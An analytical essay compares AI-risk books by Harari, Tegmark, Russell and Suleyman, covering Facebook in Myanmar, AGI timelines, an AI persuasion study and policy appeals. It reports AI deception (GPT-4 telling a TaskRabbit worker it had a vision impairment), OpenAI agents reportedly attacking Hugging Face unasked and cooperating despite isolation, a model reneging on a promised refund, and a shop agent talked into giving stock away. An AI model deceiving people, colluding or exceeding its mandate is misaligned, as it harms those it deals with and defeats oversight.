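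A dictator might also lose power to the system. Harari says that no popular democratic revolution ever overthrew a Roman emperor, but generals, relatives and other powerful subordinates got rid of dozens. In one scenario in *Nexus*, a security algorithm wakes a dictator at four in the morning, warns him that his defence minister is planning a coup, and asks for permission to have the minister killed. If the warning is true and the dictator ignores it, he may be killed within hours. If he always acts on such warnings, the algorithm can get rid of anyone by accusing them.

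Dictators have long had rival security services watch one another because they can't trust their subordinates. A careful dictator could similarly buy AI from two suppliers and have each system check the other. That might help against ordinary errors, but it would help less if the systems cooperated, as OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents did in the attack on Hugging Face.

The scenario is still a long way from how dictatorships use AI now. Iran, which *Nexus* also discusses, is a better example of current use. Its police use cameras to identify women driving without a headscarf and text them warnings. In June 2023 they said they had sent almost a million in two months. A machine detects the offence and punishment can follow with hardly any human involvement, but the system does what the clerics and police who run it want, and it strengthens their tyranny without threatening to replace them.

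Harari's third political fear is a "Silicon Curtain", named after the Iron Curtain. China blocks Google and Facebook and has its own search engines and social networks, while the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China. If this continues, the two blocs could end up with different hardware, different software and different ideas of what a person's data are for. Poorer countries would send their data to one of the blocs and buy back the finished AI. Harari cites a PwC forecast that China and North America will take 70% of the economic gains from AI by 2030. The forecast comes from the same 2017 report as Suleyman's figure of $15.7 trillion. Harari told *Noema* that a lasting split would make it very hard for countries to act together on AI or climate change.

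So far the curtain has separated platforms and supply chains more than the technology itself. Researchers in both countries use many of the same published methods, and people worldwide could download DeepSeek's R1 model. This sharing makes it less likely that the two countries will develop digital cultures alien to each other, but it doesn't build the trust between governments that an agreement on AI would need.

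### What the algorithm decided in Myanmar

Harari's claim that AI already acts as an agent depends heavily on Facebook's part in the violence against the Rohingya. *How Facebook's Algorithms Fueled Anti-Muslim Hate in Myanmar*, a passage from *Nexus*, compares two Buddhist monks: Wirathu, who spread hatred of Muslims, and Vithuddha, who sheltered Muslims in his monastery and told the rioters who demanded them that they would have to kill him too. Harari writes that in the competition for attention between such people, "the algorithms were the kingmakers". He argues that they could have recommended sermons on compassion or cooking classes, but "decided" to spread hateful conspiracy theories.

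They could have done so only in a limited sense. Facebook had built its ranking software to maximize engagement, so it would have promoted the sermons if people had clicked on them as eagerly as on Wirathu's posts. No employee picked out those posts, and in that respect the software did select them. But the company's managers chose the goal, and they could have chosen another. They had little wish to do so. Amnesty International's *Myanmar*, a 2022 statement on its investigation, explains that inflammatory posts kept people on Facebook for longer, which allowed the company to sell more advertising.

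Other people made decisions that mattered at least as much. Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part II* describes "professional-grade hatred" that came partly from an extremist wing of the country's respected Buddhist establishment. On 1 September 2017, during the massacres, the army chief, Min Aung Hlaing, announced on his own Facebook page that Myanmar had no Rohingya race. Facebook didn't ban him until the following year. The riot at Vithuddha's monastery took place in 2013, when very few people in Myanmar were online.

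Facebook also removed far less hate speech than its public statements implied. Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part III* quotes a whistleblower's complaint that the company boasted of catching over 90% of it proactively, while internal records showed that it removed as little as 3% to 5%. Both figures can be true. If users post 1,000 hateful messages and Facebook removes 40, including 38 that its software found before anyone complained, then the software found 95% of the removed messages, but Facebook removed only 4% of the total. These figures cover Facebook in general rather than Myanmar in 2017, but they show how much depended on what the company was willing to spend and disclose.

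*Nexus* answers that even if the algorithms deserve only 1% of the blame, this was the first ethnic cleansing in history that was partly the fault of a non-human intelligence. That defends Harari's claim that something new happened, but makes it much less alarming. If people were responsible for the other 99%, Myanmar is mostly a warning about armies, preachers and companies. To know how much the ranking mattered, researchers would have to estimate how far the same posts would have spread if Facebook had shown them in chronological order, and how many people acted on what they saw, and nobody has done this for Myanmar.

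### The hired worker and the CAPTCHA

Harari's other main example comes from tests of GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. In Harari's telling, researchers gave GPT-4 the goal of getting past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. It couldn't solve the puzzle, so it contacted a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. Harari accepts that people set the goal, but he says that nobody programmed GPT-4 to lie, and that once algorithms have a goal, they show considerable autonomy in how they pursue it.

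This account follows OpenAI's own report closely. The report, as reproduced by Boing Boing (2023), describes the message to the worker, then immediately the worker's suspicious question and GPT-4's private reasoning that it "should not reveal that I am a robot". Vice noticed at the time that OpenAI had published only the broad outline. The testers, ARC Evals, later released a transcript, *The TaskRabbit example*, which shows who did what.

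| Part of the episode | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
| The goal of getting an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs for a fee | The researchers |
| The plan to hire a person for this | The researchers |
| A TaskRabbit account, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it | The researchers |
| The job description, the offer of $20 and the choice of worker | GPT-4 |
| The typing, clicking and screenshots | A researcher, following GPT-4's commands |
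| The idea of asking the worker to solve a CAPTCHA at the login page | A researcher, who deleted GPT-4's own plan and wrote this in its place |
| The denial that it was a robot, and the excuse about its eyesight | GPT-4 |

GPT-4's own plan had been to pass the CAPTCHA to another copy of itself, which would have failed. The operation failed anyway because the second CAPTCHA had expired by the time GPT-4 went to enter the worker's answer.

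Melanie Mitchell, the computer scientist who disputed Russell's idea of a machine without common sense, examined the testers' role in 2023 and concluded that they had given GPT-4 far more guidance than OpenAI's report or the press coverage implied. The essay *Modern-day Ghost Stories*, which questions how an AI that couldn't solve a CAPTCHA could use a payment system, points readers to her analysis. *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4* goes further and argues that a fair tester would have stopped the run when GPT-4 got stuck, so it would never have told the lie.

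That is true, but it doesn't mean the testers came up with the lie. In the transcript, nobody suggests that GPT-4 deny being a robot or tells it what excuse to give, although the false name may have encouraged it to play a part. So Harari is right that GPT-4 deceived someone, but wrong about its autonomy, because the researchers had told it to hire a person, which was the most striking thing it did in his story. Not all his academic readers have noted the correction. Konch's (2025) review of *Nexus* in the journal *AI & Society* lists GPT-4's deception among the book's striking examples, and the review's abstract doesn't mention the testers' help.

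The attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out without being asked, is now a much better example of how AI systems can choose their own means.

### Is everything information?

Kirkus Reviews quotes Harari's view that information creates "new realities by tying together disparate things", and that errors, lies and fantasies are information too. Publishers Weekly, which found Nexus "ambitious but muddled", notes that he treats all of human history as a history of information. Such a wide definition would cover almost everything in social life, including weddings, tax forms and war songs, because they all connect people. The statement that information connects people is then true by definition and doesn't explain why some networks last and others collapse.

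Harari's definition of information also makes it too easy to refute the naive view that more information leads to truth. If lies count as information, then obviously more of it needn't bring more truth. But most people who hold the naive view mean that true ideas tend to prevail when everyone is free to speak. Harari gave *Noema* an argument against this that doesn't depend on his definition. Finding out why the Roman Republic fell takes years of Latin and archaeology, and the answer is complicated and perhaps unwelcome, while anyone can invent a simpler and more pleasing story in a minute. Truth is therefore at a disadvantage unless societies fund universities, courts and newspapers that look for it. People can check this claim against real cases.

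A related weakness is that describing everything as a network can hide who owns it. Taipei Times (2024) finds it odd that a critique of a technology driven largely by profit-seeking companies hardly mentions capitalism. The Myanmar and Loomis cases support this complaint, since in both a firm's commercial interests did much to shape what looks like a machine's inscrutable choice. Harari does discuss technology companies' lobbying and evasions, but his central contrast between humans and computers draws attention away from conflicts among humans.

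The historian Daniel Immerwahr, in an *Atlantic* review quoted by The Week, finds in *Nexus* a "taste for provocative simplifications". In the subtitle of his article, *Yuval Noah Harari's Apocalyptic Vision* (2024), he asks whether the warning helps anyone to avoid the dangers. Duncan is kinder in *Pulling Back the Silicon Curtain*. He thinks the book takes too long to reach AI but is useful and well informed once it does. In the *Noema* interview, Harari defends working at this scale by arguing that people rush to solve problems and so end up solving the wrong ones. He would rather they first understood that the danger is AI taking over institutions from within. That is a reasonable purpose for a popular book, but his readers will also need to know which institutions and which owners to worry about.

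### Can AI out-argue people?

Harari's fears for democracy assume that machines can change people's minds better than other people can. He had little direct evidence for this in 2024. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues have since tested it in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which reports four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations aimed at persuading about 6,900 people.

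In the first three experiments, people in an online survey rated how far they agreed with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged written messages with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

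The human persuaders included 56 debaters, four of them world champions, who helped to choose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Another group had qualified through a tournament with 1,154 entrants. Forty-three debaters later returned for eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

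| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the coached debaters with the AI in the same experiment, while the other rows use the AI average across all three experiments. Coaching may have helped a little, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

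In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, whereas a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at roughly human length and speed, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The people being persuaded could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

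This evidence supports Harari's criticism of the naive view, because extra information persuaded people about equally well whether it was true or false. But Harari expects bots to win people over through false intimacy, and these bots did it mainly by presenting large numbers of facts and supposed facts. A single conversation between strangers can't show what a chatbot could do after a year of friendly daily talk, so his theory about intimacy remains untested.

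The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted people again, typically about ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. A second offer of £1, about four and a half months after the first, showed no lasting effect of either the AI or the human persuaders on donations. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but nobody has tested that yet.

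Few people outside a paid survey will spend 14 minutes arguing with a stranger. A campaign's opponents can also use AI. The experiments were in writing, where AI is strongest, and the software stopped people from pasting in prepared text when they were trying to persuade someone. Friends, doctors and experienced politicians might do better than the study's human persuaders.

In every experiment, the AI argued for the position the researchers gave it. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore worry about who will own persuasive AI and which positions its developers will let it defend. A party or company with better persuasive AI than its rivals could gain a real advantage. Harari makes a more radical prediction, that AI will invent its own stories and bring people to live by them. These experiments can't test that prediction because people chose the message.

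## From an unknown date to a reason to act now

Harari warns about machines that already recommend posts and assess loan applications, so he hardly needs to predict a date. Tegmark, Russell and Suleyman warn mostly about machines that didn't exist when they wrote. None of them claims to know when those machines will arrive, yet all three want people to start preparing now.

### What the books say about dates

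Tegmark relies on polls but draws only a modest conclusion from them. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* describes surveys that ask AI researchers when human-level AI will become at least 50% likely. It concludes that the experts disagree, "so we simply don't know". At a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, the median answer was 2045, but some researchers guessed hundreds of years. The book-summary publisher Shortform says that *Life 3.0* gives the median as 2055. The Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* says only that most of the researchers guessed before 2060, which fits either figure. Shortform also presents 2055 as Tegmark's own forecast for superintelligence, but the poll recorded researchers' guesses about human-level AI.

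A larger survey from the same period, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), found that machine learning researchers gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at all tasks within 45 years, or by about 2062. When asked instead about automating all human jobs, they gave 120 years, although a machine that beat people at every task could presumably do every job. They also expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026, but ChatGPT was doing so by the end of 2022. A follow-up in 2022 moved the date for all tasks to about 2060, and another in 2023, after ChatGPT, moved it to 2047. These forecasts depend so much on the wording of the question and the year's news that they are poor evidence for any particular date, though they are good evidence of uncertainty.

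At a meeting of the World Economic Forum, someone asked Russell when superintelligent AI might arrive. He said it might be within his children's lifetime, and stressed that this was off the record. According to his account, which Dihal quotes, the *Daily Telegraph* had an article online in less than two hours, illustrated with rampaging Terminators. His guess was vaguer than the headlines suggested, since a child may live another seventy years. He also wrote in 2019 that success in creating such AI was quite unlikely within the next few years.

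His reason was that the field still lacked some important ideas. He told Aventine that there had been perhaps 12 to 20 conceptual breakthroughs in the history of AI, and that human-level AI might need another five or ten. He didn't turn this into a date, but if 12 to 20 breakthroughs took about 65 years, one came every three to five and a half years, and five to ten more at that pace would take between 16 and 54 years. This estimate is weak because it depends on what counts as a breakthrough. *Human Compatible* also insists that "speed alone won't give us AI", but companies have since got much further with faster computers and more data than that sentence suggests.

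Suleyman and Bhaskar complain that people discuss either today's chatbots or a speculative AGI at "some hazy point in the future", and neglect what comes in between. They expected this middle stage, which they call artificial capable intelligence, to arrive between 2025 and 2028. Its tasks would range from organizing a retirement party to running a hospital or an invasion. These differ so much in difficulty that two people could disagree for years about whether AI had reached this stage, which is one reason Suleyman proposed a test for it.

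Harari gives no date for AGI. According to CleanTechnica, he calls human-level intelligence a deeply misleading yardstick because AI is developing into something alien rather than human. He does say that AI will probably be able to create new forms of life in the next few decades. Fortune (2023) reported a 2023 talk in which he compared current AI to an amoeba and said it could become a T. rex within 10 or 20 years. Nobody could check that forecast, because he didn't say what an AI T. rex would be able to do. His expectations have also changed a great deal. In a 2024 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he recalled that in 2016 AI had seemed like a tiny cloud on the horizon that might take decades or even centuries to arrive.

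### Rutherford and Szilard

Tegmark's institute and Russell tell the same story to show why nobody should be sure that superintelligence is far away. On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in *The Times* the next morning, went for a walk, and thought of a way to get power from atoms while crossing a road near Russell Square.

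Physicists had known since Einstein's work of 1905 that atoms contained enormous amounts of energy, but they had no efficient way to extract it. Szilard's idea was to use neutrons, which a nucleus doesn't repel because they carry no electric charge. If a neutron split a nucleus and released two more neutrons, those could split two more nuclei and release four neutrons, then eight. After 20 steps, a single neutron would have led to about a million.

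Russell exaggerates in *Human Compatible* when he writes that the problem went from impossible to essentially solved in less than 24 hours. Szilard didn't know of any element that would behave this way, and he spent years investigating the wrong ones. Chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938, and Szilard confirmed a few months later that it gave off enough neutrons. The first reactor ran in December 1942, more than nine years after the walk.

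The story shows that an outstanding expert can be completely wrong about what is possible in his own field, and that one missing idea can arrive without warning. It doesn't show that any other breakthrough is near, since people remember Rutherford's remark because it was proved wrong so quickly. The Future of Life Institute also lists errors in the other direction. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth meeting predicted that ten men could make significant progress in two months on getting machines to use language and improve themselves. The institute also asks what happened to fusion power plants and flying cars. Someone who had heard only about fusion would conclude that experts always promise too much.

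Szilard's later conduct may support Russell's argument better than the famous walk does. He patented the chain reaction in 1934 and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, years before anyone knew whether it would work. He thought the possibility was serious enough to prepare for without knowing when it might happen.

### Asteroids, Mars and lead time

Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replies that the right time to start work on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068 to work on it. He also thinks Ng chose the wrong comparison, because hardly anyone is trying to move billions of people to Mars, while companies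 and governments are spending huge sums on making AI more capable. He thinks this research is more like a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe there.

The second answer is persuasive but may be a little hard on Ng. The Future of Life Institute says that Ng does care about AI safety but prioritizes nearer problems because he expects human-level AI to take longer.

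The asteroid comparison supports a narrower claim than Russell needs. Astronomers would know the asteroid's size, speed and date of arrival, so engineers could start work on a specific problem. His story about an alien civilization's email also includes a time frame, which is 30 to 50 years in the version quoted by TIME. AI researchers have no date, and in 2019 they didn't know what kind of machine they would have to control. Waiting is riskier without a date, but it is also harder to prepare usefully for a machine whose design is unknown.

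The following example, with invented figures, shows how much a delay could matter. Suppose AGI has a constant chance *p* of arriving in any given year, and safety research takes 20 years. The chance that AGI arrives before the research is finished is

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*d* + 20)

where *d* is the number of years people wait before starting.

| Yearly chance of AGI | AGI comes first if research starts now | AGI comes first if research starts in ten years |
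|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 26% |
| 2% | 33% | 45% |
| 5% | 64% | 79% |

With a yearly chance of 2%, waiting ten years raises the risk from 33% to 45%. The delay matters even without assuming that AGI is near or that takeoff will be fast. Scott Alexander makes a similar point in his review of *Human Compatible*. He says Russell is defending a much weaker claim than Bostrom did, which is that if technology keeps advancing, machines will at some point become smarter than people, and maybe we should worry about that.

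But the calculation assumes that a year of research now is worth as much as a year of research later. Suppose work in the first ten years is only half as useful, because researchers are guessing what the machines will be like. Finishing would then take 25 years, and the risk with an immediate start would be 40%, so starting early would gain only about half as much. If the early work were useless, starting early would gain nothing. Robin Hanson's objection in *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, that waiting until problems are concrete has usually made sense, applies here.

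Hanson's argument has at least one good counterexample. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's choices between pairs of short video clips taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. Some of them were working on it for safety reasons. Companies later adapted the method to train chatbots, which are very different from the robot. But it also made chatbots much more useful, which helped speed up the race to build them, and the table leaves out this effect. Russell's assistance games have been used less so far.

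There is a separate dispute about how much early research would be enough. Russell ends his chapter on the sceptics with a joke of Alexander's, in which both sides say that nobody should panic and that a couple of bright people should probably start on the preliminaries. The sceptics stress the first point and the believers stress the second. Dihal agrees that a few brilliant people should think about superintelligence but stresses "a few", because she thinks global warming or a world war is a bigger threat to today's children. The lead-time argument doesn't address her point, because it gives a reason to start but no way to decide how many people should work on AI instead of the climate.

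### A million dollars on Amazon

With his test, Suleyman tries to replace the unknown date with something people can observe. In Alan Turing's 1950 test, a machine passes if a human judge can't tell it from a person in a written conversation. Suleyman thinks this shows little about what a machine can do. In his "modern Turing test", an AI gets $100,000 and has to make $1 million on Amazon within a few months. It would have to devise a product, write a business plan, find a manufacturer and list the item for sale (Fortune, *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated*, 2023).

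Fortune reported in June 2023 that Suleyman expected an AI to pass the test within two years. *The Coming Wave*, published that September, gives a more cautious forecast. The passage quoted in LessWrong's *Book review* predicts that AI will pass with a few minor human interventions within a year, and fully autonomously "within three to five years", or between 2026 and 2028. Nobody appears to have reported a pass by the earlier dates, but there is still time for the last forecast to come true.

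The closest trials so far have involved much smaller sums. In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. It gave discounts to anyone who argued for them and sold metal cubes at a loss, and its funds fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. In a second phase, reported that December, newer models with better tools mostly stopped losing money. But when journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* tried a version in their office, they talked it into giving away much of its stock, including a PlayStation.

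Models do better in simulations. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, an AI starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000, a sixteenfold increase. Suleyman asks for a tenfold one. But Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000, and simulated customers are easier to please than real ones. The model also promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it. Suleyman's test, as he describes it, measures only the money made, so an AI could pass it by committing fraud.

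A success could also be due to luck. If an AI had only a 1% chance of turning $100,000 into $1 million, and 100 people each gave a copy the money, there would be a 63% chance that at least one copy succeeded, and that success would make the news. Failure would be hard to interpret too, because very few people could multiply their money by ten in a few months, and many copies of a capable AI trying at once would compete away one another's profits. The average result of many runs would be better evidence than a single success.

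### The forecasts of 2026

The most careful recent survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), for which the institute questioned AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) in April and May. Its demanding definition of AGI requires a system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and to cost no more than five times as much as the person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039.

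The experts' median date of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century, so the overall chance by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40% rather than 50%. By 2039 it is about 20%. Spread evenly over the years until then, that is a little under 2% a year, so the invented figure in the example above is close to what these experts believe.

Volunteer forecasters on the website Metaculus give earlier dates, but for different achievements. On 26 July 2026, the site listed August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI, a single system that can pass a text-based Turing test, solve pronoun puzzles, do well on a school maths exam and learn an old Atari game. It listed October 2032 for a "general" AI, which must also keep up a two-hour conversation with pictures and sound and assemble a model car.

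| Forecast | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Puerto Rico poll, 2015 | Human-level AI | 2045 or 2055, depending on the source |
| *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* | AI better than people at all tasks | About 2062 |
| Russell, 2019 | Superintelligence | Within his children's lifetime |
| Suleyman and Bhaskar, 2023 | Artificial capable intelligence | 2025 to 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 | AI better than top professionals at nearly all non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
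| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "General" AI | October 2032 |

The institute's panel may have underestimated the pace of AI progress. It also forecast METR's measure of the longest software task, in the time a skilled person would need, that an AI can complete 80% of the time. The median expert expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. The same experts expected the record to reach eight hours by about 2030, and the superforecasters said 2028. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the doubling time of such task lengths at 4 to 4.5 months in their *Q1 2026 Timelines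 Update*. Going from just over three hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings, so at that pace the record would reach eight hours near the end of 2026. But the measure covers software tasks with clear answers, and an AI that could do them all might still be a poor lawyer or head teacher.

Earlier dates can also weaken the case for starting now. If AGI had an even chance of arriving by October 2032, and the yearly chance stayed constant, a 20-year research programme starting today would have a 90% chance of finishing too late. Waiting ten years would raise that to 97%, a smaller difference than in the original example, because the programme would probably fail either way. Starting today and finishing in five years would cut the risk to 44%. An early start could be enough on the dates that Tegmark and Russell had in mind, but on the earliest current forecasts people would also have to do the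 research much faster or slow down AI development.

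## What the books ask for and what their authors did next

In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark asked for more research on AI safety and didn't ask anyone to stop building AI. In 2023 his institute called for a six-month pause, and in 2025 it called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it will be safe. Russell and Harari signed both appeals. Suleyman went to Microsoft, where he runs a team building what he calls "humanist superintelligence".

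The books ask different people to act, and only some of the proposals come with a way to make anyone comply.

| Author | Who must act | What they must do | What would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | AI researchers and their funders, then the public | Study how to control AI, agree on principles, discuss what future people want | Mostly reputation and funding |
| Russell | AI researchers, then governments | Build machines that are unsure what people want, and regulate AI | Law, once engineers know what it should require |
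| Suleyman | Companies, governments, researchers and the public | Take ten steps towards containment | Licences, audits, export controls and treaties |
| Harari | Legislatures, courts, universities and the press | Keep institutions able to correct their mistakes, and ban bots that pose as people | Law, and voters who can remove a government |

### From research to a pause

Tegmark had begun to act on his advice before *Life 3.0* appeared. In *When Machines Run Amok*, Rose names him with Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Nick Bostrom as a leading proponent of research on problems such as how to switch off an intelligent machine in time. After the Puerto Rico conference in 2015, Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for such research. In January 2017 the institute held another meeting, at Asilomar in California, which produced 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of the participants.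 One is that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and another is that superintelligence should benefit all humanity rather than one state or organization.

Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI endorsed the principles, and their companies then raced each other. Both men may have been sincere, but nobody had settled what would count as cutting corners, who would check, or what would happen to a company that did.

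Tegmark also wants a much wider conversation about where humanity should go. In *Life 3.0 Max Tegmark Book Review*, Wyatt (2020) notes that Tegmark sees no consensus on which futures are desirable and treats this as a reason to keep talking. Public discussion could help people decide what to ask of governments, though it can't by itself restrain a company.

The *Publishers Weekly* reviewer thought the call for research on control in *Life 3.0* "sits awkwardly" beside Tegmark's admission that controlling godlike machines will be almost impossible. Tegmark partly answers this, because he is more hopeful about giving a machine the right goals in advance than about confining it afterwards. But if research on goals fails, the only safe choice left is not to build the machine, and *Life 3.0* says little about how people could keep to that choice.

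His institute took up this question on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. In an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, it asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to write shared safety rules that outside experts would audit. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that the letter focused on imagined future minds and neglected harms that companies were already causing, such as the exploitation of workers.

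No leading company announced a pause, and Musk, who had signed, was setting up a new AI company. Tegmark told *The Guardian* that September that executives privately agreed with him but felt trapped in a race to the bottom. If so, persuading them one at a time could not have worked, since any company that stopped alone would fall behind. The letter addressed this by calling on governments to act, but it included no plan for checking who had stopped.

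### Russell and the burden of proof

Russell was cautious about regulation in *Human Compatible*. He wrote that a law requiring AI to be safe and controllable would have little effect, because those words had no precise meaning for engineers, who knew of no way to meet the requirement. That was a reason to do the technical research first.

He has since proposed rules that a regulator could enforce without defining safe AI in general. In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that people should have a right to know whether they are dealing with a machine, that no algorithm should be able to decide to kill a person, and that AI systems need an off switch that works if they break into other computers or copy themselves. He also said that regulators should take systems that break the rules off the market. Under this approach, the regulator only has to recognize a few kinds of unacceptable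 behaviour, and the developer has to show that its system won't engage in them.

Nobody can yet prove this about a large language model, so a strict version of the rule would keep them all off the market. Russell accepts that consequence. He compares AI with nuclear power and aviation, where a company isn't excused from showing that its design is safe just because the proof is hard.

Rules that apply only to products on sale would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was still evaluating its agents. To prevent such attacks, rules would have to cover what developers do with models inside their own companies.

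Russell and Harari also co-wrote a policy paper, *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), with Yoshua Bengio and 22 others. They asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics. They also wanted governments to be ready to license the most capable systems and to halt development if worrying abilities appeared.

### Institutions and counterfeit people

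Harari puts more trust in institutions than in any particular rule. *Nexus* offers democracies four principles for the computer age. Whoever collects information about people should use it to help them. Nobody should gather all of it in one place. If governments and companies watch citizens more closely, citizens must be able to watch them more closely too. The system should also leave people room to change and to rest.

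Self-correction also needs independence. Wink (2025), in notes on *Nexus*, highlights Trofim Lysenko, a Soviet agronomist who rejected genetics and prospered because Stalin backed him, while the geneticist Nikolai Vavilov died in prison. Soviet biologists knew how to find errors, but reporting them had become dangerous. Harari grants that constant correction also has a downside. Scientific journals can question everything partly because they don't have to police the streets or command an army.

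Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari* argues that if AI displaced every other source of information, it would have no way of finding out what it didn't know. It therefore couldn't be relied on to correct itself, even though machine learning works by reducing errors. If a hospital let an AI read all its scans and used those readings as its record of who had cancer, it would never find the tumours the AI missed, however much data it collected. Doctors would have to keep checking some patients independently, which costs money and may look pointless for years.

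Harari's most specific proposal is to ban bots that pretend to be human. He compares them to counterfeit money, which governments suppress because people would otherwise stop trusting the currency. In a passage from *Nexus* quoted on Goodreads, he rejects the objection that a ban would violate free speech, arguing that bots have no rights. He would still welcome an AI doctor that answers questions day and night, as long as it doesn't pretend to be human.

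The free speech argument is incomplete. A bot has no rights, but the person running it does, and a court could treat the bot's messages as that person's speech. A narrower law has a better chance of surviving a court challenge. Since 2019, California has prohibited people from using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. That law predates *Nexus* by five years.

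A ban would be harder to enforce than laws against counterfeiting money, because banknotes have features that are difficult to copy and social media accounts don't. A platform could demand identity documents from every user, but dissidents who post anonymously would lose their protection, and the platform would hold even more of the personal data that Harari wants to keep scattered. The ban would work best against companies that run chatbots openly, because regulators know where to find them, and worst against foreign intelligence services.

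### A ban or a safety requirement?

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second appeal. The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* links it to the 2023 letter. In a single sentence, the signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep control, and the public strongly supports it. The institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, as well as researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Suleyman wasn't among the prominent signatories the institute announced.

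The signatories disagree about what the statement calls for. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes Russell's view that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban. The wording allows both readings, because the prohibition would work like a licence that developers have to earn if scientists could soon agree on a safe design, but would be permanent if they never could.

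Much therefore depends on who decides, which the sentence doesn't specify. It also sets no level of agreement for consensus and doesn't specify whose public has to approve. The definition of superintelligence is uncertain too. Hardin defines it as AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, whereas Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes it as vastly more capable than humans, a threshold that a company might reach years later. A short text probably attracted more signatures than a detailed one would have, but legislators would have to supply the missing details.

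Tegmark overstated the public's support when he said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He based this on a poll that the institute released with the statement, in which 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. The other 95% could include people who wanted only light rules or had no opinion. The more relevant figure is the 64% who thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. That is still a clear majority, though a campaigning organization chose the questions.

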